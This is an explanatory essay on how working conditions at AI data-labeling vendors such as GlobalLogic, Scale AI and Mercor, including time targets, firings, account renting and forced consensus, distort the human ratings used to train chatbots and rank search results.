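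Google told Fraizer that Hitachi employed the raters and was responsible for their working conditions. It had earlier told NPR much the same about raters at another vendor, Appen. But a client can affect how raters work without setting their terms of employment, because vendors compete for its projects.

### A union's survey of data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, was organizing GlobalLogic's raters. Between April and July 2025, the union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed US data workers. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives the results for 160 workers, 15 of whom also gave interviews averaging an hour.

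TechEquity and AWU-CWA tried out the questions for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. They said on its entry page that one aim was to support organizations building worker power. Unhappy workers had more reason than contented ones to respond, so the percentages may not hold for US data workers in general. The percentages also don't describe Google's raters alone, because respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

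Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Half the survey respondents said their employers were somewhat unclear about the metrics workers had to meet to remain in good standing, 36% said very unclear, and only 14% said completely clear. A Digitive worker said nobody would give a straight answer about what the company was collecting or why. Vague metrics could make it harder for raters to defer to the checker, because they don't know what the checker rewards. But vagueness could also make raters more cautious, so that they copy whatever has passed before.

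AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that 87% of their survey's respondents "regularly" received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. This is a little misleading, because the figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed results, 20% said it happened several times a day, 26% several times a week, and 37% at least once a month. Even so, a little under half had this problem every week.

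In late 2024, Google widened the range of answers that its raters had to judge. They could previously skip a specialized Gemini answer if they lacked the "critical expertise" to assess it, but Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A historian can tell whether a medical answer is well organized, so these ratings still provide some information. But three historians may all notice the clear writing, miss a wrong dose, and agree on a high score.

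A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said they had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the variety of answers raters saw each day. The worker didn't say how GlobalLogic calculated accuracy. If it compared each rater's preferences with someone else's, the target would be unrealistic. Two careful people choosing independently match 97% of the time only if about 98.5% of careful people would choose the same answer (0.985² + 0.015² ≈ 0.97). Even on the easier pairs in Liu and colleagues' model, a careful rater matches the expert only about 90% of the time. A 97% target is more reasonable for tasks with a written rule and a clear answer, such as spotting a banned type of image.

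### Five minutes per task

About 69% of the survey's respondents had to meet an "average estimated time", or target time, for each task. More than half of these workers said this time was often too short to complete the task accurately. More than 60% said they escalated or skipped tasks for this reason at least once in a while, and 33% did so every week. As with the Indian annotators who skipped ambiguous products, the tasks that most need careful judgment may not get it.

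One Digitive worker checked facts all day with five minutes for each task. A Telus worker described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. This worker believed that Telus paid only for the target time, so ten minutes on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay. If so, a rater on the $14 an hour that some Telus raters reported would earn $7 an hour by taking twice the target time. The hourly wage would then work as a piece rate for slow tasks, since the rater would get a fixed sum for each one however carefully they did it.

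Vendors set productivity targets in several ways. In 2012, an anonymous Google rater at the vendor Lionbridge told Search Engine Land, in *An Interview With A Google Search Quality Rater*, that the company used special "Time to Rate" tasks to work out how long each kind of rating should take. Lionbridge measured only speed on these tasks, not accuracy. Raters who later missed their productivity goals went on probation, during which they couldn't work.

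A target can also come from a vendor's bid for work. Another Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, at a meeting, the man in charge of all the rating projects for Google warned raters to get their times down or they wouldn't have jobs, "because we don't have this project yet". If the worker remembered this correctly, the raters had to speed up to help win a contract. Google needn't have asked for faster work, though it would presumably have noticed which bidder offered it.

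Raters complained about speed before Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarizes a Bloomberg report on people at Appen and Accenture who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour.

Rushed raters will make more mistakes, and their mistakes will probably be more alike. Given enough time, one rater might test the code in an answer while another looks up its sources, but with two minutes, both may judge by length, formatting and a confident tone. A vendor that saw only their labels might conclude that the shorter time target had made its raters more consistent.

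GlobalLogic may have gone further. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and union member, said that raters who didn't know something were supposed to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research, so that they could finish in five minutes. Raters who ask Gemini will probably get much the same reply, whereas separate research might lead them to different sources. If Gemini also wrote the answer they are judging, it may repeat its original mistake. NVIDIA barred its raters from using language models. Lauzon's account is one person's, and it doesn't show how often raters followed the advice.

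### Firings at GlobalLogic

In January 2025, Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, and other union members sent a survey on pay and working conditions to all their roughly 1,800 coworkers through the company's social channels. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned using those channels during working hours. In a recording Fraizer reviewed, a manager told raters they could still chat about books and pets, but money and days off weren't really appropriate subjects.

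Levario complained to Hitachi and lost his job the following Monday, about four hours after GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied. Fortune (2025) reports that the union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging that the company had fired him for bringing up pay and that the firing had made his coworkers afraid to speak. GlobalLogic later fired Michael Bailey, another organizer, after he shared a recording of his own disciplinary meeting in a private union chat. The company declined to comment to Fraizer.

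GlobalLogic also laid off hundreds of raters in early 2025, and by May it employed about 1,400. Rachael Sawyer, who worked there through a subcontractor, said people learned they had lost their jobs when their logins failed on a Monday morning. In September, almost 250 more people lost their jobs after several raters complained about differences in pay, according to AFP (2025). The timing makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation. But if those raters were the only ones who complained, most of the people dismissed either lost their jobs for some other reason or were punished for their colleagues' complaints.

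These disputes were about pay and the union. None of the accounts describes anyone losing a job over a rating, but the firings may also have discouraged other objections, as the layoffs at xAI may have.

GlobalLogic also restricted discussion of the work itself. Fraizer reports that it forbade content moderators from asking one another too many questions, but expected them to be 97% accurate. Raters who don't confer give independent judgments, which is an argument for the rule, but they also can't find out if half the team has misread an instruction.

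### Raters who have to agree

The Lionbridge rater, by contrast, described a system that required raters to confer. The rater believed about six people judged each search result. If their ratings differed, Lionbridge returned the task to them, and they had to debate it in written comments until they agreed. If they couldn't agree, a moderator read the comments and chose a rating. Moderators were Lionbridge employees and, as far as the rater knew, former raters who had been promoted.

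Such a debate can correct mistakes. One question in Lionbridge's hiring test paired the search "crispy cream" with a page about guitar equipment. The page sold a product called Crispy Cream, so the correct rating was "Useful", but it looks irrelevant to anyone who assumes the person wanted Krispy Kreme doughnuts. A rater who had missed the product would be right to change their rating once a colleague pointed it out.

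But Lionbridge also judged raters partly by how many tasks it had to return to them. The rater granted the ratings were subjective, but said each one "has to be similar to what other raters have said". Every disagreement therefore took up the rater's time and hurt their record. This puts raters in much the same position as Prendergast's yes-men, except that they must predict their colleagues' opinions instead of a boss's.

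The rater had needed a moderator only once and said that others usually agreed after hearing a good reason. They may have been persuaded, or they may have given in to save time because they had a productivity goal to meet, and the final rating doesn't show which. The interview is one person's account of search ratings in 2011 and 2012, and Google's current vendors may settle disagreements over Gemini differently.

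Suppose three raters compare pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is better, and each rater picks it 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right on 34.3% of pairs (0.7³) and all three are wrong on 2.7% (0.3³), so they are unanimous on 37% of pairs. When they are unanimous, they are right 93% of the time (34.3 / 37).

The table compares this with two kinds of forced consensus and with a time limit so short that all three pick whichever answer is better formatted. It assumes that the better-formatted answer is the better answer 60% of the time.

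| How the three raters work | Pairs with unanimous labels | Majority label correct | Correct when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote separately | 37% | 78% | 93% |
| Discuss until the minority gives in | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| Discuss until everyone accepts the most stubborn rater's view | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Have no time to read and go by formatting | 100% | 60% | 60% |

A lab that treated the three labels as independent opinions would put the chance that a unanimous label is correct at 93%, when the true figure might be as low as 60%. The agreement score is 100% in all three cases where the raters no longer judge separately.

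Forced consensus does the least damage when the minority gives in, because the final labels are then as accurate as a majority vote. But the lab can no longer see which pairs the raters disagreed on. These make up 63% of all pairs, and the majority is right on only 70% of them, so they are the most worth rechecking.

When the choice between answers is a matter of taste, consensus exaggerates the more common taste. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the more cautious of two answers. If each rater votes separately, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the cautious answer a lead of about 0.41 points in the reward model. If groups of three discuss each pair until the minority gives in, the cautious answer wins in 65% of groups, and its lead grows to about 0.61 points. The chatbot would then learn a stronger preference for caution than the raters have, even if every rater was honest and careful.

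Vendors could keep the benefits of discussion by having each rater vote before seeing anyone else's comments, then sending the lab both that vote and the final one. The first votes would show how much raters really disagreed, as long as the vendor didn't also penalize them for disagreeing at that stage.

### Does averaging solve the problem?

Google says in a help page on Search that it uses raters' responses to evaluate changes, but that the responses "don't directly impact how our search results are ranked". It adds in a blog post that the ratings are a data point it considers in aggregate. If that is right, one rushed or deferential rater can do very little harm.

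A rater's score may not directly move the scored page up or down, but it can help train a model that ranks other pages. In its September 2025 opinion in the antitrust case over Google's search business, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described RankEmbed, an AI model that helps rank results. Its two main sources of data are raters' scores and search logs. The court found that models trained on this data had contributed to Google's quality advantage over its rivals.

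Google's practice seems to have changed. Marie Haynes, who writes about search, recalls that in 2018 Google's Danny Sullivan replied "We don't use it that way" when asked about using rater data for machine learning. The post has since disappeared, but his answer may have been accurate at the time.

Ratings would affect Search even if Google used them only for evaluation. Google says it made more than 4,800 improvements to Search in a single year, and it uses ratings to help decide whether an improvement works well. If hurried raters prefer pages that look authoritative at a glance, Google will tend to keep the changes that promote such pages.

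Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes that raters make independently, but it does much less about mistakes they share. If all raters' errors have the same variance, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n ratings is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. Take a correlation of 0.1, which is fairly low. Ten raters are then worth about five independent ones, 100 are worth about nine, and 10,000 are worth just under ten. Adding raters soon becomes almost useless, while lowering the correlation, for instance by giving people time to do their own research, would help a great deal.

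Google can also average over many tasks, which removes shared mistakes that favor different kinds of answers on different tasks. It doesn't remove a consistent slant, such as a preference for fluent writing over correct content, because that skews the ratings in the same direction on every task.

Google's statements on the two pages are about Search and may not apply to Gemini. Ratings used in RLHF affect a chatbot much more directly than ratings used to test a finished change. Fraizer also reports that Levario drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products, and an instruction written by one person isn't averaged with other people's.

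Google could check how much of its raters' agreement is real by giving a random sample of tasks to people who have plenty of time and no contact with one another, then comparing their labels with the usual ones. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to make this comparison, because they would need the raters' scores. The court ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but the governments suing Google conceded that it would not have to hand over those scores.

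## Scale AI: vendor incentives and workers the lab cannot identify

Google also bought training data from Scale AI, a San Francisco vendor that recruits freelancers online through two platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Google was its largest client, accounting for about $150 million of its revenue in 2024, according to Verdict, which cites Reuters. A lab that buys from such a vendor relies on it to know who the raters are and whether they did the work. The way the lab pays the vendor partly determines how hard the vendor tries to find out.

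### What each kind of contract rewards

A lab can pay the vendor per accepted task, per hour of rater work, or at a fixed price per batch. The vendor pays the raters under separate terms, which may differ in form.

Suppose a lab orders 1,000 comparisons. Each one takes a careful rater 30 minutes and a hurried rater 10. The vendor pays raters $30 an hour and has no other costs, and the lab accepts every comparison. The table shows how much the vendor would keep under three contracts (all prices are invented).

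| What the lab pays | Vendor keeps if raters are careful | Vendor keeps if raters hurry |
|---|---|---|
| $20 per accepted comparison | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| $20,000 for the batch | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Raters' wages plus 30% | $4,500 | $1,500 |

The first two contracts reward haste equally, but a vendor paid per comparison also gains by delivering more of them.

The lab can refuse to pay for bad work, but even if it accepted every careful comparison, it would have to reject more than half of the hurried ones before careful work became more profitable. The vendor also has a reason to learn how the lab checks the work. If the lab's researchers relabel a sample and compare the answers, the vendor can raise its acceptance rate by teaching raters the researchers' tastes, much as Prendergast's yes-men conform to their managers' opinions.

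Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Outlier pays its freelancers by the task. Paying by the task shifts the reward for haste from the vendor to the rater. At $15 per comparison, a careful rater in the example earns $30 an hour and a hurried one earns $90. The vendor keeps $5 per comparison in both cases, so it has little reason to slow anyone down unless the lab complains.

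Mercor, a vendor that competes with Scale AI, advises labs to avoid per-task pay. In *Incentive Structures*, a guide for clients, Mercor argues that people paid by the task rush, skip hard tasks and do just enough to avoid discipline. It adds that vendors paid this way look for the cheapest labor, review as little as they can, and have "no incentive to be transparent about how the data is produced". Mercor recommends hourly pay with a fixed percentage on top for the vendor, which is how it charges its own clients.

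The argument about haste is sound, and the Indian annotators who skipped ambiguous products are consistent with it. The argument about secrecy also applies to vendors paid a percentage of hourly wages, who gain by hiding idle hours just as vendors paid per task gain by hiding rushed work. Mercor concedes that hourly raters may work slowly and that vendors may recommend people who are more qualified, and more expensive, than the job requires. In the example, replacing a $30 generalist with a $60 specialist would double the vendor's hourly fee.

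Although OpenAI paid Sama by the hour, workers described a heavy daily quota that OpenAI said it hadn't set. But Sama charged a flat rate, so it could keep more by paying workers less. Mercor's percentage fee would remove that incentive.

Mercor also suggests mixing the two systems, for instance by capping the paid time per task or adding a bonus for quality. It warns that a cap discourages people from taking complex tasks, and that quality bonuses need an objective rating and tend to cause disputes. For preference comparisons, the rating would often measure agreement with a reviewer, so the bonus would reward raters for deferring to reviewers.

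### Spam in a program for experts

Blum's *Internal docs*, a June 2025 report for Inc. magazine, describes the trouble Scale AI had when it recruited quickly for Google's Gemini. The program, called "Bulba Experts" in internal documents, was meant to employ experts in the relevant fields. Landymore's summary of Blum's findings, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, dates the trouble to 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, although those dates are more than a year apart.

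The documents describe a problem with spam, which they define as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". A former queue manager at Remotasks, whose job was to review and approve contributors' work, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees for some projects but nobody verified them. The manager also said the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task. The figure of 800 is one person's recollection and may be imprecise.

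To catch spam, Scale AI had reviewers read submissions and advised supervisors to run them through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. Memos and guidelines also called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some of those Scale AI caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

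A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Such safeguards would be compatible with much of the story. A memo about catching AI-written entries is evidence both that spam arrived and that the company tried to stop it. Scale AI could have paid a spammer and then deleted the work, in which case Scale AI lost money but Google's data was unharmed.

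The amount of spam that reached Google is unknown. Suppose 40% of submissions were spam. If reviewers caught 90% of it and removed nothing else, about 6% of the delivered data would be spam. If they caught half, the share would be 25%. Safeguards existed in both cases, so the spokesperson's statement doesn't show how much spam got through. Landymore wonders whether spam explains the errors in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, but offers no evidence.

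Not all of Scale AI's work in this period was bad, since NVIDIA considered the original HelpSteer ratings it bought from the company in 2023 good enough to publish. Quality probably varied a lot between projects, depending on how fast each one had to grow and how closely the client checked the work.

Spam is an extreme form of low effort and has little to do with deference, but measures against it can also affect honest raters. A reviewer with hundreds of suspicious accounts to check has little time to tell an unusual opinion from a careless answer, and banning a whole country removes its honest raters too.

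In March 2024, Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, according to an investigation by the news site Rest of World that Gold cites. Remotasks told them in a message that it could not provide service in their location. Its parent company, Scale AI, later told AFP instead that it had closed Kenyan labelers' accounts for breaking internal rules, and that it had paid for all completed tasks. The labelers said it still owed them money. Both explanations might be true if the company left Kenya because of widespread rule-breaking, but in that case Kenyans who had broken no rules also lost their work.

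### Accounts for sale

An honest rater in a banned country can return by pretending to be somewhere else. Higher pay is another reason to pretend, because Outlier sets wages by what is customary in each country, so a European or American account earns much more than a Kenyan one.

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two journalists went undercover in the market for such accounts. One posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain. "Felix", a man with a Kenyan phone number, offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name and began signing up through a residential proxy, which makes a user appear to be connecting from an ordinary home. Outlier sent a code to Bartolome's phone and asked for his photo ID. The journalists stopped there, so they didn't learn whether Outlier would have approved the account. Felix said he obtained ten such accounts a day.

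Bartolome also tried to buy an account from "Rehan", who said it paid $35 an hour. He sent $70, then another $30 for a browser extension, and received nothing except a demand for $50 more. Some of the trade is therefore fraud against buyers, and there are fewer working accounts than advertisements. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups sold access to real and fake accounts. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider alerted it.

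The journalists' other experiment produced better evidence. Posing as "Tudor", they advertised for people to work on Outlier accounts for 40% of the earnings, and spoke to six interested Kenyans. "Jonathan", a mathematics specialist, sent images showing dates, project names and the address of the Italian proxy he said he used. "Victor" showed a Canadian account and said its owner let him keep half the pay. "Mugo", who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. All of them had a reason to exaggerate their experience, though Mugo had little reason to invent the blocked accounts.

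Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. It did not directly say whether it could be certain that the person who signed up was the one doing the work. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier said the company had started banning many more people.

Work done on a borrowed account can still be good. Victor thought accounts were suspended for poor work, and a Kenyan chemist may judge a chemistry answer better than the Canadian whose name is on the account. Borrowed accounts do more harm when the lab wants to know what people in a certain country prefer. If it pays for Italians' opinions on which answer sounds natural or polite, a careful mathematician in Nairobi can't supply them, and the delivered data will still list the rater as Italian.

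Splitting the wage also weakens the incentive to work well. If an account paid $35 an hour, Tudor's terms would give the rater $14 and leave $21 for someone who does none of the work. Removal is also less of a threat to a rater who has a second account. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some labelers keep several accounts so they can carry on working if they are removed from one.

### What an account number hides

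A lab often receives ratings marked only with account numbers, which don't show whether ten accounts belong to ten raters or to one. In the earlier example, three raters are each right 70% of the time, and their majority is right on 78% of pairs when they vote separately. If one person holds two of the three accounts and answers the same way on both, that person decides every vote, so the majority is right only 70% of the time. The share of unanimous labels that are correct also falls, from 93% to 84%.

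This happens more often on smaller projects. If one person holds ten of the 200 accounts on a project and the vendor assigns accounts at random, two or more of the ten will judge the same pair less than 1% of the time. If that person holds ten of the 30 accounts on a specialist project, it will happen on about 25% of pairs. Projects that need rare expertise are therefore the most exposed, and the lab is also least able to check their answers itself.

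A lab that sees only account numbers also can't tell why raters leave. When a number stops appearing, the rater may have found a better job, or the vendor may have removed them for submitting spam, living in a banned country, or disagreeing too often with a reviewer. The lab needs to distinguish these cases because losing spammers improves the data, while losing dissenters makes it look more certain than it should. A suspended rater who returns under another name looks like a new recruit.

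The vendor knows much more about the workers than the lab does. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* says the company may collect a worker's name, country, phone number and background, and sometimes asks for government ID and location. DeleteMe, a privacy company, notes that Outlier may share this data with its customers. So a lab that knows only account numbers may have chosen not to ask for more.

Outlier also watches some people as they work. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice from August 2026 about this monitoring. Under the notice, monitored projects can capture a worker's screen about once a minute, and what the captures show can lead to suspension or withheld pay. Workers may refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on those projects. Scale AI says its checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and make payments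 accurate.

The privacy group noyb objects to the amount of data involved. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb announced five complaints to regulators in four countries and put the number of Outlier workers at more than 900,000. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and no regulator has ruled on them.

These checks make it harder to rent out an account, but an owner willing to show their face when asked could still let someone else do the rating. Screen captures are evidence about hidden action because they can show that a rater never opened the second answer, though not what the rater thought of it.

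Anonymity can also help a lab get honest judgments. An xAI tutor, whose employer knows their name, may hesitate to reject an answer that Musk would favor. A freelancer whom the lab knows only as a number can reject the same answer without the lab's managers knowing who did. But this protection is weak because the vendor knows who the freelancer is and could remove them for a minority view that the lab might want to hear.

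It would be better for a team separate from the reviewers to verify that each rater is one real person with the stated qualifications, then issue a permanent pseudonym. The lab would see the pseudonym, the rater's full record and the reason for any removal, while reviewers would see only the label. Pseudonyms would offer less protection on small projects, where a reviewer might recognize a rater's writing.

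Scale AI, like GlobalLogic, limits what workers can discuss with one another. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid them to name customers or to share project information, including task instructions, with other contributors. The rule protects clients' secrets, but it also makes it harder for raters to learn that a colleague lost work for following the same instructions.

### A competitor buys into the vendor

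In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. The deal valued Scale AI at $29 billion. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale AI that year, but it decided to stop using it and began talks with other vendors.

Google was reportedly concerned about secrecy. Storyboard18, also relaying Reuters, reports that AI companies feared working with Scale AI could expose their research priorities and plans to Meta. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* notes that vendors often see clients' private datasets and unreleased products. Vendors can learn about a lab's plans even from an ordinary order. If a lab suddenly wants 5,000 comparisons of answers about Brazilian tax law, its vendor learns something about its next product, and the guidelines will describe which mistakes its current model makes.

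Apart from any conflict of interest, Scale AI's security was weak. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, drawing on Business Insider, reports that the company kept clients' project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The files included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. A stranger could also have edited some of the files, although TechRepublic mentions no case of anyone doing so.

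OpenAI left as well, but Meta's investment may not have been the reason. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had begun winding down the work before the deal, and that Scale AI had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs.

The investment also gives Scale AI, which is half-owned by Meta, a reason to assign its best raters to Meta and weaker ones to Meta's rivals. None of the reporting says that Scale AI did this. A rival that saw only account numbers would have trouble noticing if its most experienced raters moved to Meta's projects.

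Owning a large share of the vendor may not have given Meta good data either. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a hostile commentary on the deal, cites a TechCrunch report that Meta found Scale AI's data below standard and turned to Mercor and another vendor, Surge. Casilli concludes that Scale AI defrauded Meta, but the evidence in the commentary is much too weak to support that. A lab might buy from several vendors because they are good at different things.

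Labs can change vendors easily. Sacra cites the vendor Handshake's description of data labeling as a commodity with low switching costs. This pressures vendors to do good work, but also to avoid annoying the client by questioning its instructions. Changing vendors can also alter the ratings, as the contrast between NVIDIA's two vendors suggests. A lab that changed vendors mid-project could mistake a difference in ratings between vendors for a change in its model.

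Raters moved as well. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, contractors complained of lower pay, long unpaid onboarding and less work after the Meta deal, and said more people were leaving. A rater who left Outlier for another vendor could judge the same lab's model again under a new account number, and the lab would count them as a different person.

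## Mercor and OpenAI's contractors: unnamed clients, timers and dismissal

Mercor, the vendor that advises labs against paying by the task, gained clients who left Scale AI after Meta's investment. Three friends founded it in 2023, and by October 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used it. Mercor has about 300 full-time employees, and about 30,000 contractors work for it each week.

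Two articles describe this kind of work from the contractors' side. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), an article for WIRED, recounts 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months. Both quote a Slack message comparing workers to fish waiting for someone to drop in food, so they may partly describe the same project. They may also be more negative than the average contractor's experience, since people who like the work have less reason to risk it by talking to a reporter.

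### A client with no name

Katya, a former journalist, joined a Mercor project where hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours, and other contractors reviewed the result. Managers called the lab "the client" and didn't tell her what the project was for.

According to Dzieza, projects normally have code names. Workers who discover the client's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues, because a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids them to name the client or describe the work. Some workers are so nervous about breaching it that they invent code names for the code names, and refer to a project called Raven as "Poe" in public forums.

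A senior employee of a major data company, talking mainly about schedules, told Dzieza that labs "want to keep us in the dark" and that vendors "inevitably" do the same to contributors. Labs often don't know what data they will need, or are still comparing vendors' prices, so a purchase can fall through after the vendor has trained a thousand people for it. The purpose of the work can fail to reach contributors in the same way, as happened on the damaged-car project in Sofia.

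Secrecy protects the labs' plans. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, pointed out that it also benefits the labs because workers who can't describe their past work can't use that experience to ask for better pay. Secrecy probably also makes workers more dependent on the good opinion of whoever runs their current project.

### Target times and unpaid hours

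Mercor tracks contractors' time with Insightful, a program that monitors everything they do on their computers. If they don't type for a few minutes, it displays a message asking whether they have been working. Mercor can deduct time the program classes as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI.

Typing is a poor measure of a rater's work. Someone who spends ten minutes comparing two long answers may type nothing, while someone who skims both and writes a quick explanation looks busy. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the software measures one activity, typing, and may penalize the careful comparison that the lab most needs.

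Chris, who used to write for reality television, noticed that people who admitted on Slack to exceeding a target time were gone the next day. He couldn't know why they had left, but he began turning Insightful off while he read instructions. If he reached the target time before finishing, he stopped the clock and completed the task for free.

Unpaid work also makes the vendor's records wrong. Suppose a task takes five hours, the target is 3.5, and the pay is $50 an hour (an invented rate). A contractor who stops the timer at 3.5 hours and finishes the task unpaid earns $175, or $35 for each hour worked, and the task is recorded as taking 3.5 hours. A manager who trusts the record has no reason to allow more time and might allow less. The annotators in India met rising targets in much the same way, by working longer for no extra pay.

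A retail expert responded differently. Her job was to write "stumpers", requests that a lab's model would fail to carry out, and her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that they couldn't answer. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and make it more human.

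This is direct evidence that someone under time pressure gave a client something other than what it had paid for, although it comes from one person and concerns a prompt rather than a judgment. The substitution could matter a good deal. Labs pay for stumpers because models fail in ways that are hard to predict, and a chatbot may be bad at identifying its own weaknesses.

Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said demands rose while time limits and pay fell. He describes how this can happen without anyone intending to rush workers. A lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which gives the lab a cost estimate and hires chemists. They complete a batch, and the project pauses while the lab tests it. The lab then asks for a slightly different kind of data. The new instructions make each task take longer, so the vendor's estimate is now too low, and the vendor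 either cuts pay or tries to speed people up.

Mercor's usual hourly contract would by itself reward slow work. But a vendor that estimated 3.5 hours per task and billed for five could easily lose the next order to a rival.

The best-documented pay cut was on a Mercor project for Meta called Musen, which paid $21 an hour. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that more than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, on tasks that included comparing models. Mercor told them that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) dates this announcement to November 11, 2025. Mercor soon offered them places on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour. A contractor who had worked on both said the tasks were the same.

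Mercor told Business Insider that the publication's information was "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which part. In its email to contractors, the company said the new rate would bring steadier work and that they could work more hours. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week at $21 an hour would have to work just over 39 hours at $16 to earn as much.

Contractors also got less help. According to Dzieza, Mercor removed the support channels from Slack and stopped contractors from messaging one another, and nobody could find a team lead. Thousands of people filled the remaining channels with questions about what to do. Many of them probably ended up guessing when a case was unclear.

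Katya suspected that Mercor was finding out how little it could pay "without jeopardizing the data". Meta is well placed to tell whether the data suffered, because many of the same people did the same tasks before and after the change. It could check whether they worked faster, agreed with one another more, or chose longer answers more often. The comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of pay, since the support channels disappeared at the same time and the people with better options may have left. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

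### Learning what the reviewer wants

On her first project, Fowler graded conversations between users and a chatbot from 1 to 5 and explained each grade. The managers wanted her to copy the explanations word for word from the scoring guidelines, because original language might "throw the model off".

This rule changed what raters wrote, though not necessarily the grades they gave. It would make the explanations consistent and easy to process, but useless for checking whether a rater had thought about the conversation, because a careless rater can paste the same sentence as a careful one. A rater who noticed a fault that the guidelines didn't mention would have no sentence to paste.

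On a later project, she wrote detailed captions for videos, and reviewers graded the captions from 1 to 5. The annotators couldn't see these scores until the managers revealed them after a few weeks. Most people were scoring around 2. The managers threatened to "offboard", or remove from the project, anyone who consistently scored lower. They also promised a "golden batch" of tasks to people who regularly scored 5 and finished tasks in well under the recommended time.

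The reviewers' corrections were tiny. One told an annotator to replace "red" with "maroon", and another wanted "grunting" instead of "grunt". Fowler concluded that the standard was vague and kept changing. Some corrections may have been right, because the object may have been maroon and a lab training video models may care about the difference. But scores kept falling however hard people worked, which would be odd if the standard were stable and they were learning it.

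An annotator whom Fowler calls Linda studied each task that earned a 1 to understand the problem, and each task that earned a 5 to see what had gone well. Fowler counts Linda among the project's sycophants, which is a little unfair, since any conscientious person might learn a new job that way. But we can't tell from the scores whether Linda was learning to describe videos or to predict her reviewers' scores.

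Managers recruited new reviewers from the annotators with the best scores. Some of those annotators would have scored well because they were the most accurate, and others because they were the best at matching the current reviewers. Promoting the second group would pass the current reviewers' habits on to the next reviewers, and the scores would look increasingly consistent.

Other workers got too little guidance. Lawyers, designers and scientists told Dzieza about inexperienced managers who gave contradictory instructions. Chris said that the reply to a careful question on Slack might be a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment". That instruction would suit a lab that wanted his honest preference, but he believed he would lose the job if he judged wrongly, so he had a reason to look for whatever answer the project would accept.

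Contractors often lose their work without learning why. Between February and April 2026, Fowler was hired for and then dropped from seven projects on four platforms. Typically the Slack channel vanished and the documents stopped opening. Surge AI, another large vendor, often doesn't tell people that it has removed them. Workers on its platform, Data Annotation Tech, log in to find an empty dashboard, which happens so often that they call it "the dash of death". One of them, a Texan with a master's degree in divinity, had been teaching voice models to answer with suitable emotion. When his dashboard emptied and the support button stopped working, he wondered whether he had worked too much or the quality of his work had slipped.

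An explanation would at least limit what the remaining workers worry about. If Surge had told the Texan he was too slow, his colleagues might have hurried but would have had no new reason to change their opinions about tone of voice. Without an explanation, they may wonder whether he was dismissed for disagreeing with a reviewer too often.

Jonathan, a television writer who earned $150 an hour evaluating scripts for OpenAI, said that he curried favor with team leads, who seemed able to hire and fire at will. He did not say that he had graded a script differently to please them. On the captioning project, Fowler noticed that the angriest people on Slack began to disappear. They may have been removed for complaining or may have quit in disgust. Either way, those who stayed were probably more compliant on average.

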